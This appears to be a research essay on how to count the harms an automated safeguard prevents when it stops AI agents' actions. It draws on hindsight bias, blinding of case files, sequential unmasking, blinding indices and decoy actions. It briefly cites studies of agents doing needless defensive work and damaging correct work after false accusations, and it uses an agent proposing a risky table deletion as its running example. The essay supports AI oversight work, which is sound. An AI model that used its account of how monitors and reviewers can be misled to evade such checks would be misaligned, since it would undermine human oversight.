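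Fischhoff accepted that people can learn from an outcome. He imagined a judge who has seen four identical struggles, two of them won by the Gurkas, and then hears of another Gurka victory. The judge may properly raise the estimated probability of a Gurka victory above 50%. Counting victories would give three out of five, or 60%. After 20 victories in 40 struggles, one more would raise the estimate only to 51%. Fischhoff conceded that nobody can be certain of the right probability for a unique event, but he doubted that legitimate learning explained his results.

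### Where the defence runs out

Hedden calls his defence partial because people may still revise their views by more than the outcome warrants. Neither of his reasons applies to Baron and Hershey's bypass case, which states the risk outright, yet students still rated the decision lower when the patient died. They were rating the quality of the decision rather than its likelihood of going wrong, but the result shows that an outcome can change people's verdicts even when they have nothing left to learn from it.

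People also struggle to judge what somebody could have foreseen. Sanchirico describes an experiment by Kamin and Rachlinski about a city that could pay someone to watch a drawbridge for debris in winter. The researchers encouraged participants to favour the precaution if the chance of a flood was above 10%. Fewer than a quarter of those who judged in advance thought the chance was that high. Other participants, acting as jurors, received the same background but also learned that a flood had occurred, and well over half of them put the earlier chance above 10%.

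Sanchirico warns that experiments of this kind can overstate the error if they don't allow for legitimate inference from the outcome. A juror may suspect, for example, that the city knew more than the briefing contained. People asked what they themselves would have thought without the outcome have no such reason to use it, and Sanchirico considers it plainly irrational if they do. Fischhoff's students used the outcome even when he told them to answer as if they did not know it.

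The blog post *Only fools avoid hindsight bias* argues that it can be rational to shift one's memory of an earlier estimate toward the known outcome. People are often unsure how confident they were, and if they trust their own judgment, they should take the outcome as a sign that they had leaned the right way. Commenters replied that if someone gave a number at the time, that number was their estimate, whatever happened later. The post accepts that the shift is not rational for someone who is certain what their earlier judgment was. A panel can avoid most of this dispute by writing down its estimates before it learns anything more.

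Courts have disagreed about the same problem. *Hindsight Evidence* (Wittlin, 2016) discusses *Sherrod v. Berry*, in which a police officer shot a driver who had reached into his coat and turned out to be unarmed. Most of the appeal judges thought the jury should not hear that he was unarmed, because the officer could not have known it. The dissenters thought this fact could help the jury decide how the driver had moved, which witnesses disputed, and whether to believe the officer.

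The dissenters' argument would have been much weaker if there had been a clear video of the movement. A stopped action usually has a similar record, because the operator can save the exact command and the information the safeguard used. The more complete that record is, the less reviewers can legitimately learn from an outcome about what information the safeguard had.

### What a flag is worth

The flag can be treated in the same way. Suppose 20% of a certain kind of action are harmful, and the safeguard flags 90% of the harmful ones and 30% of the harmless ones. Of 1,000 such actions, 200 are harmful and 800 are harmless, so the safeguard flags:

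0.90 × 200 = 180 harmful actions

0.30 × 800 = 240 harmless actions

share of flagged actions that are harmful = 180 ÷ 420 ≈ 43%

A reviewer who knows only the type of action should therefore raise their estimate from 20% to 43% after learning that the action was flagged.

The reviewer needs the 90% and the 30% to do this calculation, but the operator is holding the review to find out how accurate the safeguard is. If the operator already knew these figures and the 20%, it could multiply the number of stops by 43% and wouldn't need a panel.

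If the vendor's figures are wrong, the panel's verdicts will repeat the error. Suppose the safeguard is useless and flags 30% of harmful and harmless actions alike. Then only 20% of its flags are right, and 1,000 stops prevent 200 harms. A panel that believes the vendor's figures and has little other evidence will report about 430 prevented harms. The operator may then take that count as confirmation of the figures.

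Benchmark accuracy figures don't necessarily solve this, because the safeguard may perform differently on live systems, and the people who labelled the benchmark may have seen the safeguard's flags.

### Give reviewers everything the safeguard had

Showing reviewers the information behind the flag, instead of the flag itself, avoids the circularity. Philosophers call this principle "screening off". Weatherson (2009), in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, illustrates it with a detective who finds a suspect's fingerprints at a crime scene. The fingerprints are evidence of guilt because they suggest that the suspect was there. If the detective already knows that the suspect was there during the crime, the fingerprints add no further evidence of guilt.

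For a stopped action, the equivalent condition is:

probability of harm given the case file and the flag = probability of harm given the case file

This holds for an ideal reader if the safeguard based its flag only on information in the file. Suppose the safeguard flags a deletion whenever the access log shows that another program read the table in the past year, and the log shows this for 90% of harmful deletions and 30% of harmless ones. A reviewer who sees the log entry and judges its importance correctly will already put the chance of harm at 43%. Judging its importance takes knowledge of databases or of the results of testing similar deletions, but not of the safeguard's accuracy.

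If this reviewer then treats the flag as further evidence, the odds triple a second time:

0.75 × 3 = 2.25, or a probability of about 69%

Weatherson describes a similar double counting, in which someone reaches a judgment from the evidence and then counts the judgment as extra evidence.

Hiding the flag from reviewers who lack the log causes the opposite error. They have no reason to put the chance of harm at anything other than 20%, so a panel of them would expect 84 harms among the 420 stopped actions, when the true number is 180. An operator should hide the flag only if it also gives reviewers the information the flag was based on.

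The operator can usually do this for an automated safeguard by saving its exact input. It is harder when the safeguard is a person, who may have noticed something that nobody recorded. The saved input may also include another program's risk score. That score is a second flag, so the file should contain the facts behind it instead.

Real reviewers are not ideal readers. A classifier trained on thousands of incidents may respond to a pattern that an engineer would miss in the same file, and the flag could prompt the engineer to look again, much as the software helped inexperienced radiologists find aneurysms. Hedden makes this point about people who are unsure what the evidence supports, and he worries that hiding outcomes from jurors could make their judgments less accurate.

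Forensic laboratories have had a similar debate. The National Commission on Forensic Science's *Ensuring That Forensic Analysis Is Based Upon Task-Relevant Information* argues that examiners should rely only on information relevant to their task. The blog post *More on Task Relevance in Forensic Tests* (2015) asks what should happen if potentially biasing information would make an examiner's conclusions more accurate. It points out that statisticians often prefer a biased estimator because its estimates tend to be closer to the truth.

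That can be a good trade for a single verdict but is a poor one for a count. Many of the reviewers' independent errors in both directions cancel out over 1,000 files. The flag, however, biases all reviewers in favour of the safeguard whose record they are checking, and that bias doesn't cancel out. Faults that reviewers overlook without the flag don't cancel out either, but the operator can estimate how often reviewers miss them by giving them control actions.

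Reviewers may not agree on which facts are relevant. In *What do forensic analysts consider relevant to their decision making?*, Gardner, Kelley and colleagues (2019) found no consensus among forensic analysts and concluded that each discipline needs to decide what is relevant before it can control what its analysts see. A safeguard's operator should likewise specify what a case file will contain before choosing the cases. Otherwise someone who knows the flag will judge relevance file by file, and may pick the facts that support the flag.

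### What to show for each purpose

The same stopped action may come up for review several times, for different reasons.

| Purpose | Show | Hide |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding live whether to release the action | The full case file, the flag, its stated reason and any known error rates | Nothing relevant |
| Scoring the safeguard | Everything the safeguard had, then the results of checks made on every file | The flag, its reason, other risk scores and how similar cases ended |
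| Learning from an incident | Everything, including the outcome | The flag and the outcome, until reviewers have written down what they would have expected |

An engineer deciding whether to release an action needs the best available answer about that action, and the flag can help. Some bias may also do little damage to this decision. With the 2% threshold from Turan's example, the engineer would hold the action whether the estimate was 20%, 43% or 69%. The safeguard's reason should still include a fact the engineer can check, such as a billing job's entry in the access log, rather than just a warning of data loss.

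Operators need fresh verdicts to count prevented harms, even though reusing these live decisions would save work. The engineers who made the decisions had seen the flag, and they were judging whether the action was safe enough to run, not how likely it was to cause harm.

Scoring the safeguard involves two questions that call for different information. Reviewers should first say whether the stop was justified, using only the information the safeguard had. They can then receive facts established later, such as whether a working backup existed, and estimate how likely harm was. However, if engineers look for dependent programs only in files with alarming flags, they will find reasons for concern mostly in those files. The operator should run the same checks on every file in the sample and report the reassuring results along with the worrying ones.

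When a team studies an incident in which an action did run, it needs to learn partly from the outcome. How much it should learn depends on what it knew before. Baron and Hershey point out that a player learns something about the proportion of red cards by drawing from an unfamiliar deck, but nothing by drawing from an ordinary deck and putting the card back. Likewise, a failed billing run should change a team's estimate of the risk of the next deletion a lot if the team had little idea how often such deletions go wrong, and much less if it had tested hundreds of them.

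Before the team reads how the incident ended, it should still record what it would have expected to happen. Fischhoff warned that people who underestimate how surprising the past was test their own rules weakly and find little reason to change them. If the team decides that anybody could have seen the billing failure coming, it may blame the engineer who approved the deletion and miss the more useful lesson, that some dependencies will always escape notice and that the company needs backups it can restore before the next billing run.

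## Blinding the case files, and how much it helps

Having reviewers write down an estimate before they learn the outcome or the flag helps only if the case file reveals neither. An agent's raw log usually reveals both, because it contains the safeguard's decision, the agent's reaction and often a note from the engineer who handled the alert. Someone therefore has to remove this information from each file before a reviewer opens it.

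### The procedure

1. Cut the log just before the safeguard's verdict, so that the agent's proposed action is the last entry.
2. Remove all traces of the verdict, including the safeguard's reasons, its risk score, the agent's later steps and metadata such as a file name containing the word "blocked".
3. Keep everything that was available when the safeguard decided, including facts it looked up for itself.
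4. Put every file into the same format, whether or not the safeguard stopped the action.
5. Have each reviewer work alone and record a probability of harm and a level of confidence.
6. Only then reveal the flag, and log any change to the verdict with the reason for it.

The person who prepares the files sees every flag, so that person should not also be a reviewer. Some forensic laboratories have a case manager prepare the files. Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues (2022), in *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions*, write that such methods work best when a case manager or a fixed protocol filters information before it reaches the examiner. For agent logs, a script can do most of the redaction, which also keeps the case manager from deciding file by file what looks important.

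Blinding needs to cover scores as well as written reasons. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, participants compared an unknown criminal's face with three possible matches, each with a similarity score that the researchers assigned at random. Participants thought the faces with higher scores looked more similar. A risk score of 0.91 left at the top of a case file could influence reviewers in the same way, even if the case manager has deleted the written reason.

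Human labels are also a better check on a machine's labels when people assign them without seeing the machine's. Brown and colleagues asked three people to label why AI reviewers had abandoned 97 correct verdicts, without showing them the labels a group of AI models had already assigned. The models had labeled 26 of the reversals as caused by invented evidence, but a majority of the three people chose a different cause for 18 of those. If they had seen the models' labels, they might have accepted many of those 18.

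Other recent studies of agents follow parts of this procedure. For *ParanoiaEval* (2026), a benchmark of unnecessary defensive work by coding agents, two experts who had not built the tasks labelled each run without seeing the AI judge's prediction or each other's labels. They then discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studies agents that damage correct work after a false accusation. Its protocol fixes the definitions before anyone draws the sample, hides the agents' identities and all automated results from the experts, and keeps the experts' independent labels after a third expert has settled disagreements. However, the experts still learn the outcome, because they inspect the final state of the system.

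The review form needs blinding too. Reviewers who are asked "Was this stop justified?" learn that the safeguard stopped the action. Asking "Should a safeguard stop this action?" instead gets the same judgment without revealing the flag.

### One log before and after blinding

Suppose the agent that wanted to delete the customer table left the following log.

| Entry in the raw log | In the blinded file |
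|---|---|
| 02:10. The company asks the agent to free up space on the server | Kept |
| 02:14. The agent finds a large table that nobody has written to for eleven months | Kept |
| 02:15. The agent searches the code for the table's name and finds nothing | Kept |
| 02:16. The agent proposes to delete the table | Kept as the last entry |
| 02:16. The safeguard checks the access log, which shows that a program read the table last December | Kept, but moved to the description of the system |
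| 02:16. The safeguard gives a risk score of 0.91 and blocks the command because it "may destroy data needed for customer billing" | Removed |
| 02:17. The agent apologises for the blocked command and offers to compress old files | Removed |
| 08:40. An engineer closes the alert and notes that all systems are normal | Removed |
| File name "blocked_0417", status "awaiting approval" | Replaced with a random number |

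The reviewer still learns that a program read the table in December, probably the most important fact in the log, but doesn't see the safeguard's conclusion from it. The reviewer also doesn't see the engineer's note that all systems are normal, because that note could make the deletion seem less dangerous.

The agent's apology is the most obvious leak. Cutting the log removes it here, but would not remove an apology for an earlier stop in the same run. If the safeguard had also stopped the agent from deleting another table at 02:05, the agent's apology for that attempt would come before the cut and reveal the earlier stop to the reviewer. The case manager can replace such an apology with a plain fact about the system, for example that the other table still exists. Another option is to sample only the first stopped action from each run, provided the final count covers runs instead of individual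 stops.

The access-log entry can cause a less obvious leak. If the safeguard checks the access log only when a command looks risky, only those commands' files will include the result, and reviewers may learn to recognise stopped actions by the extra line. The case manager should run the same check for every action in the review, using the data as they stood when the agent proposed the action. Deleted passages should leave no black bars or gaps, since these show that something was hidden.

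### Recording the verdict before revealing the flag

The last two steps come from a method in forensic science called sequential unmasking. Quigley-McBride and colleagues illustrate the need for it with an FBI error. Senior examiners said they were "100%" certain that a fingerprint connected with the Madrid train bombing belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, but they were wrong. After a computer search picked out his print as similar, the examiners compared it side by side with the print from Madrid without first analysing each one separately. The colleagues who verified the match also knew the first examiner's conclusion. A panel would repeat these mistakes if its reviewers saw the risk score and flag while reading each file and knew the verdicts of earlier reviewers.

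Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, proposed a stricter version called linear sequential unmasking. The examiner analyses the print from the crime scene, documents the analysis and states how confident they are in it, and only then sees the suspect's print. The examiner can still revise the first analysis within limits, because the suspect's print may reveal a real oversight. A laboratory might cap the number of changes, allow additions but no deletions, or have a second examiner who doesn't know the context review any change to a confident judgment. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI laboratory put more emphasis on a linear approach partly because of the findings on the Mayfield error.

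Itiel Dror and Jeff Kukucka later extended the method to fields that don't involve comparing two samples. The laboratory decides in advance what examiners will see and in what order, based on how strongly each piece of information pushes towards a conclusion, how open it is to interpretation and how relevant it is to the task. Quigley-McBride and colleagues rated another examiner's decision about the same material 4 out of 5 for biasing power and 5 out of 5 for irrelevance. A safeguard's flag is also somebody else's decision about the same material, so experts should see it last. After giving their first verdict, they should see the facts that the company established later and estimate the likelihood again before they see the flag.

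The count of prevented harms should include only estimates that reviewers made before they saw the flag. Dror and colleagues point out that documenting a change in judgment doesn't rule out bias as the cause, but only makes that possibility easier to see. Controlling the order in which reviewers see information may not protect the final verdict either. In *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*, participants judged the manner of death, such as suicide or homicide, in cases of a single gunshot wound. Those who saw the autopsy findings first later changed their conclusions to fit the other case information, so the order made little difference.

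Later changes to an estimate are still worth logging because they may reveal something the reviewer missed. Suppose a reviewer reads the safeguard's reason, notices the December entry in the access log, and raises an estimate from 20% to 70%. A second reviewer who doesn't know about the flag can then assess that entry. If the first reviewer can't point to any fact that explains the change, it is more likely to be deference to the safeguard.

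Some changes in reviewers' judgments will have nothing to do with the flag. Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite a study in which fingerprint experts who examined the same prints twice reached a different conclusion 10% of the time. An organiser can estimate how often this happens in a panel by asking reviewers to reconsider some of the files without giving them any new information.

### Asking reviewers to guess

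Researchers rarely check whether blinding worked. The review *Sham controls in device trials for chronic pain* cites a sample of 1,599 blinded trials, of which only 31 reported a test. The usual test is to ask people to guess what the researchers hid from them. In a safeguard review, reviewers would guess which actions the safeguard had stopped, after recording their verdicts but before learning the answer. The files must include decoy actions that the safeguard did not stop, because otherwise the right answer would always be "stopped".

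Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, explain several ways to score the answers. Bang's index, named after one of them, gives a separate score for each group:

Bang's index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) ÷ all answers

An index of 0 is what blind guessing would give on average, 1 means that every guess was right and −1 means that every guess was wrong. If reviewers correctly identify 35 of 50 stopped actions and nobody abstains, the index for the stopped actions is:

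(35 − 15) ÷ 50 = 0.4, or equivalently 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4

With only 50 independent guesses, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.15 to 0.65. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues give rough limits of 0.2 or 0.3 for acceptable blinding but advise against relying on them too heavily.

The index for the stopped actions means little without the index for the decoys. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues describe an acupuncture trial in which almost everyone thought they had received real acupuncture, including 19 of the 21 people who received fake acupuncture. All 42 people who received real acupuncture guessed correctly, so their index was 1, which on its own would suggest that blinding had failed completely. Similarly, if reviewers guess "stopped" for 35 of 50 stopped actions and 35 of 50 decoys, the indices are 0.4 and −0.4, and reviewers can't tell the two groups apart. If they guess "stopped" for only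 15 of the decoys, both indices are 0.4, so something in the files distinguishes the groups.

Experts can remain almost completely blind to whether a machine was involved. In *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* (He, Kwan and colleagues, 2023), cardiologists guessed whether an initial reading of a heart scan came from an AI system or a human sonographer. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues calculated blinding indices of 0.07 for the AI's readings and 0.09 for the sonographers'. The cardiologists were right in about 57% of the nearly 2,000 cases where they guessed, which is more than chance would explain. So small an advantage over chance would satisfy a panel organiser, but the review *Reinventing the echocardiography workflow* slightly overstates the result when it states that the cardiologists could not tell the readings apart.

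In another 1,520 cases, the cardiologists answered "don't know". Such answers are hard to interpret because people may have suspicions they don't want to state. *A mixed methods approach to assess the reliability of a test* describes a surgical trial with 26 patients in which researchers replaced the "don't know" answers with forced guesses. Bang's index rose from 0.15 to 0.38 in one group and fell from 0.31 to 0.08 in the other, though groups of 13 are too small to show much more than how unstable the index can be. In *Is blinding in studies of manual soft tissue mobilisation of the back*, one assessor answered "I do not know" every time, so the researchers couldn't calculate the index for that person. Reviewers should therefore have to choose an answer and state how sure they are.

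### When reviewers guess right without a leak

van der Ende, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022), in *Blinding of outcome assessors and its association with outcome*, analysed guesses from a stroke trial. Assessors who did not know which treatment 459 patients had received guessed correctly for 58.2% of them. Somebody may have let the treatment slip, but the assessors most often said they had gone by how much the patient had improved. If the treatment works, or the assessor's judgment of improvement is biased, such guesses can be right more often than chance without any leak.

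*Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching* (Lensen, Afroz and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer example of how outcomes influence guesses. Women trying to conceive received either a procedure that scratches the lining of the womb or a sham version. There was no evidence that scratching affected the chance of pregnancy. But of the women who made their first guess at the end of the trial, 14 of the 17 who were pregnant thought they had received the real procedure, compared with 44 of the 119 who were not pregnant.

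Reviewers of agents' actions will probably also guess that the safeguard stopped the dangerous-looking ones. A decent safeguard does stop more of these, so reviewers can often guess correctly even if nothing in the files reveals which actions were stopped. To check whether this explains the result, an organiser can compare reviewers' guesses about stopped actions with their guesses about decoys that look equally dangerous.

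Suppose 40 of the 50 stopped actions look dangerous but only 10 of the 50 decoys do. The table shows how often reviewers might guess "stopped" in each group.

| How the action looks | Stopped actions | Decoys, if there is no leak | Decoys, if there is a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 32 of 40 (80%) | 8 of 10 (80%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Harmless | 3 of 10 (30%) | 12 of 40 (30%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |

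Reviewers correctly identify 35 of the 50 stopped actions with or without a leak, so Bang's index for the stopped actions is 0.4 in both situations. But when there is a leak, they guess "stopped" much more often for the stopped actions than for decoys that look equally dangerous, whereas without one they guess it equally often for both. An organiser would need more files than this, because two or three guesses about the ten dangerous-looking decoys could change the result considerably.

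The danger ratings should come from people who saw only the proposed command and a description of the system. If the guessers rated the danger themselves, a leaked flag could make an action seem more dangerous to them. Part of the leak's effect would then look like real danger in the comparison.

Reviewers should also explain their guesses. A reason like "it looked dangerous" is harmless, but "the agent sounded apologetic" helps the case manager find the passage to fix. It also helps to know how confident reviewers were. In the stroke trial, assessors who were very sure of their guess were right for 24 of 28 patients, while those who were unsure were right only 53% of the time. A few very confident, correct guesses may point to a leak in those files.

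The best time to ask is less clear. Van der Ende and colleagues recommend asking both before and after the assessment, to show how much the assessment influences the guess. But Lensen and colleagues note that repeated questions may encourage people to try to find out the answer. A reviewer who has to guess after every file may start looking for signs of the safeguard instead of judging the action. It is probably better to ask once, after the whole batch, or to have people outside the panel guess instead. Outsiders who search for leaks may also find some that a busy reviewer would miss.

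### Trials with both kinds of assessor

Some of the best evidence on how much blinding matters comes from medical trials in which both blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same outcome. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, combined 21 such trials with 4,391 patients in 2012. Most outcomes required judgment, such as whether a wound had healed. For each trial, they calculated how much the treatment changed the odds of failure according to each kind of assessor, then divided the unblinded result by the blinded one:

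ratio of odds ratios = unblinded odds ratio ÷ blinded odds ratio

A ratio below 1 means that the unblinded assessors saw a larger benefit. The ratio averaged 0.64, with a 95% interval of 0.43 to 0.96, so the unblinded assessors exaggerated the effect by 36%. Suppose half of the untreated patients still have an open wound. If blinded assessors find an open wound in 33% of the treated patients, unblinded assessors would find one in only 24%.

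A 2025 analysis of the same kind covered 66 trials with 9,451 patients. Its main estimate, from 43 of those trials, was a ratio of 0.71 (0.55 to 0.92), an exaggeration of 29%. Including estimated data for the other 23 trials made little difference. The ratio was 0.57 in industry-funded trials, which suggests being especially careful when a safeguard's vendor chooses the reviewers.

A few biased verdicts were enough to cause these effects. In the trials with agreement data that Hróbjartsson and colleagues studied, blinded and unblinded assessors typically agreed on 78% of patients. In the typical trial, changing the unblinded verdict on 3% of patients would have removed the bias. Most disagreements cancelled out, and only the small surplus favouring the treatment distorted the result. A panel organiser who compares blinded and unblinded verdicts should therefore check which way they differ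 as well as how often.

Applied to a safeguard, these averages would be substantial. Suppose again that a panel that couldn't see the flags would judge 40% of 1,000 stopped actions harmful, and that the whole bias falls on flagged cases:

odds without the flag = 0.40 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.67

odds with the flag = 0.67 ÷ 0.64 ≈ 1.04

share judged harmful = 1.04 ÷ 2.04 ≈ 51%

The count would rise from 400 to about 510, or to about 480 with the 2025 figure. These counts only illustrate the size of the effect, and Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against using their average as a correction. The ratio in individual trials ranged from 0.02 to 14.4, and in some trials the unblinded assessors favoured the control treatment. Hróbjartsson and colleagues suspect that their average combines trials with neutral assessors and trials whose assessors expected a certain result, and that the bias is considerably larger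 in the second group.

### A larger comparison that found no effect

A much larger study reached a different conclusion. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) compared blinded and unblinded trials of similar treatments. It drew on 142 meta-analyses containing 1,153 trials, but these also covered the blinding of patients and doctors. For outcome assessors, it used 46 of the meta-analyses, with 397 trials, and found no sign of an average bias. The ratio of odds ratios was 1.01 (95% interval 0.86 to 1.18).

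There was also no evidence that more subjective outcomes were affected more. If anything, the estimates went in the opposite direction, from 0.94 for the least subjective outcomes to 1.10 for the most subjective, though all the intervals included 1. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the conflict with the other studies, since a simple calculation from the published intervals suggests that it would produce a gap as large as the one between 1.01 and 0.71 only about one time in 40 or 50.

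The two methods answer slightly different questions. When two people assess the same patients in the same trial, the treatment and its true effect are the same for both. Moustgaard and colleagues had to compare different trials, which may differ in other ways that hide the bias. Suppose that a treatment multiplies the odds of failure by 0.60 in tightly controlled blinded trials. In unblinded trials, which may accept a wider range of patients and supervise treatment less closely, it multiplies them by only 0.75. If unblinded assessors exaggerate the benefit by 20%, those trials will report:

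0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60

Other differences between blinded and unblinded trials could cancel out the bias from a lack of blinding, so both would report the same effect and the bias would be hidden. Moustgaard and colleagues expected these differences to make blinding look more important than it is, but they could not rule out cancellation.

Errors in classifying the trials could also have hidden a bias. Moustgaard and colleagues usually counted a trial as unblinded if its report did not mention blinding, although some of these trials may have used blinded assessors. In some trials counted as blinded, the assessors may have found out which treatment was given. Both errors make the two groups more alike. Cochrane reviewers, who wrote the meta-analyses, may have been more willing to combine blinded and unblinded trials when the results did not clearly differ.

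Studies of trials with both blinded and unblinded assessors have weaknesses too. Such trials are rare and may not be typical. The assessors also often differed in more than blinding. In one trial of a treatment for facial folds, a clinician examined the patients in person while the blinded evaluators looked at photographs. Each of the 21 trials that Hróbjartsson and colleagues combined had at least one of the possible confounders they checked for, although these did not clearly affect the result.

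For a safeguard review, the trials that used both blinded and unblinded assessors deserve more weight. A panel organiser wants to know whether people would judge the same file differently if they could see the flag, and those trials test almost the same thing. The 2020 result is a good reason not to assume that every unblinded panel is badly biased, since neutral reviewers with clear files may show little bias. Moustgaard and colleagues still recommend that trials keep using blinding until somebody has replicated their result.

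### What blinding costs

The most obvious drawback of blinding is the preparation time. If a case manager needs 20 minutes to prepare and check each file, 200 files take about 67 hours, before anyone judges an action. A script reduces this for logs in a standard format, but somebody still has to read the agent's own messages, because an apology can take many forms. The review *Blinding in Clinical Trials* notes that blinding also takes people away from ordinary practice. An engineer on a blinded panel can't ask the team that handled the alert what it knew about the table, although that would be sensible in normal work.

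Redaction can also remove facts that reviewers need. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers approved far more forbidden actions when they saw neither the user's restriction nor the agent's earlier steps. A case manager who deletes a long passage because one sentence in it mentions the safeguard could therefore lower the count of prevented harms. To catch this, somebody outside the panel should compare a few raw logs with their blinded versions and list any missing facts about the action or the system.

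Blinding a case file doesn't guarantee good judgment. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), a person with a software engineering background read 40 agent runs to locate the step where each had gone wrong. Ten of the runs were successful ones included as decoys. The annotator saw neither the outcomes nor the labels of AI judges, which prevented them from copying the judges. They avoided marking faults in the successful runs, but in the failed runs, most of the steps they marked were at points where the agent's chance of success had already fallen or did not change.

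The most serious drawback of blinding is that reviewers may miss real dangers they would have noticed with the flag, as may have happened in the ad reviews with the findings hidden. Revealing the flag after the verdict recovers some of these. Suppose a panel judges 60 of 200 stopped actions harmful, and after seeing the flags wants to add 15 more. Other reviewers receive the specific facts behind those changes but not the flags, and they agree in nine cases. The operator should publish both the blinded result of 60 and the result of 69 after the second look, because a second look that starts from the flags is much more likely to add harms than to remove them.

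## Mixing unflagged actions in with the stopped ones

Blinding reviewers by removing the flag from each case file achieves very little if they can infer it from the set as a whole. If an operator asks engineers to review 120 actions, and nearly every file ends with a deletion, a payment or a change of permissions, the engineers will soon work out that the safeguard stopped all of the actions.

If reviewers know that the pile includes decoys, which are actions the safeguard let through, they can only guess which actions it stopped. They may still expect to find harm, as people often do when asked to look for it, but this expectation now affects their judgments of the decoys too, where the operator can see it. Suppose reviewers call 40% of the stopped actions harmful. Without decoys, nobody can tell whether they would have said the same about any large deletion. If they also call 38% of similar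 unflagged actions harmful, then either the safeguard or the panel is bad at picking out dangerous actions.

### Where to find decoys

The choice of decoys determines what an operator can learn from them.

| Decoys | What they can show | What they can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Random unflagged actions | Roughly how much harm the safeguard lets through overall | Whether reviewers judge stopped actions more harshly than similar ones |
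| Unflagged actions matched on tool, permissions and task | Whether reviewers see more harm in stopped actions than in similar ones that ran | How much harm the safeguard lets through overall |
| Near-threshold actions, which the safeguard almost flagged | Whether the safeguard's threshold is in a sensible place | How reviewers treat ordinary actions |

Unflagged actions chosen at random make poor decoys. Agents spend much of their time reading files and running searches, and a reviewer whose case file ends with a directory listing will guess at once that nobody stopped the action. But only a random sample represents everything the safeguard let through. Suppose an agent took 100,000 actions in a year, the safeguard stopped 1,000 of them, and reviewers call 2 of 200 random decoys harmful. That 1% rate implies about 990 harmful actions among the 99,000 unflagged ones, nearly as many as the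 safeguard stopped. The estimate is very rough, with a 95% interval of about 120 to 3,500. Reviewers who wrongly called 1% of harmless actions harmful would also arrive at 990, even if the safeguard had missed nothing.

Matched decoys are much harder to recognise. For the customer table, a good match would be another large, old table that an agent with the same database permissions deleted while freeing up space. The operator should not match on the safeguard's reason for the stop. If the safeguard stopped the deletion because a program had read the customer table in December, it would probably have stopped the deletion of any other table with a similar read on record. The decoy will therefore usually lack one, and reviewers should be free to notice this difference because it is relevant to how dangerous the deletion was.

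If a rule blocks every delete command on the live database, there are no unflagged deletions to match with the stopped ones. The operator can instead use deletions from before the rule took effect, or from a similar system without the rule, as long as the files don't reveal their age or origin.

Near-threshold decoys require a safeguard that produces a score. If the safeguard stops actions that score 0.80 or more, the decoys might be those that scored between 0.70 and 0.79. They closely resemble stopped actions, but they are also the unflagged actions most likely to be dangerous. If reviewers call many of them harmful, the threshold may be too high or the reviewers too suspicious, and the verdicts alone don't show which.

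Matched decoys are the best default for counting prevented harms. An operator that also wants to know what the safeguard misses should draw a separate random sample and report its results separately.

### Decoys that ran

Unlike stopped actions, decoys usually ran, so the case manager has to remove any record of a later complaint, repair or restored backup from the file.

The state of the system can also reveal which cases are decoys. If the case manager lists the tables in the database today, the customer table will still be there because the safeguard stopped its deletion, whereas the decoy's table will be gone. The description of the system should therefore come from a snapshot or log made before the proposed action. If some case files have no such record, it is safer to leave the detail out of every file, or to replace those cases if reviewers can't judge them without it.

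A decoy may be harmful, since safeguards miss some harmful actions. Suppose reviewers call 18 of 120 decoys harmful, or 15%. Those verdicts could all be false alarms, or all be correct. If six of the decoys were really harmful and reviewers recognised five of them, the other 13 verdicts were false alarms among 114 harmless actions, a rate of 11%. As long as reviewers are at least as likely to condemn a harmful action as a harmless one, their false-alarm rate on these decoys can't be higher than 15%, apart from sampling error. Measuring the actual rate requires control actions with known effects.

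Because the decoys ran, engineers can also investigate their effects once the reviewers have finished. They should check all 120, not just the 18, or they will find only the misses that the panel already suspected. A deletion may have been harmful even if nobody has complained, because a yearly job that needs the data may not have run yet.

### Disputed mammograms among ordinary ones

Experts who review breast-cancer screening face the same problem as experts who judge only stopped actions. Some women are diagnosed with cancer between screening rounds, after radiologists read their last mammogram as normal. When experts review those mammograms to decide whether someone missed the cancer, they know that every woman in the set was later diagnosed.

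McCann (1999), in *Radiological review of interval cancers in Stockholm*, summarises a study by Moberg and colleagues that tested decoys as a remedy. Reviewers read 59 of these disputed films both on their own and mixed at random with 416 other screening films, 390 of which showed mainly no malignancy. To count as having found a missed cancer, a reviewer had to mark the place where it later appeared.

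| Reading | Share of the 59 disputed films judged to show a missed cancer, by reviewer |
|---|---|
| Mixed with other films | 15%, 15%, 12% |
| Disputed films only | 27%, 27%, 25% |

Mixing in normal films cut the number of apparent misses by almost half. It also showed how often individual reviewers would have wrongly called back healthy women, with rates of 3%, 8% and 11%.

The lower figures are probably fairer to radiologists, because reviewers are judging whether someone doing ordinary screening should have seen the cancer, and the mixed pile is closer to ordinary screening. This reasoning only partly applies to stopped actions, because whether the deletion would have broken the billing run doesn't depend on how carefully anyone reads the file. If reviewers judge fewer stopped actions harmful when decoys are added, they may be less biased, or they may be less attentive and missing real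 dangers.

Mixing may also leave some of the bias in place, because reviewers still know they are taking part in a review. *A True Screening Environment for Review of Interval Breast Cancers* (Gordon, Borugian and Warren-Burhenne, 2006) compared two ways of reading 21 disputed films. In the standard review, radiologists read 17 to 20 such films for every 80 normal ones and knew it was a special review. They judged that six of the 21 (29%) showed a missed cancer. The researchers then changed the identifiers on the same films and slipped them into the daily work of three experienced radiologists, at most one a day. These radiologists judged that only three (14%) showed a missed cancer. With so few films, the difference could easily be chance, but it suggests that decoys alone don't reproduce normal working conditions.

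An operator whose engineers approve agents' actions every day could try something similar by putting an old stopped action into the approval queue. The system would have to block the action even if an engineer approved it. The engineer would also be giving a decision to approve or refuse, not an estimate of likelihood.

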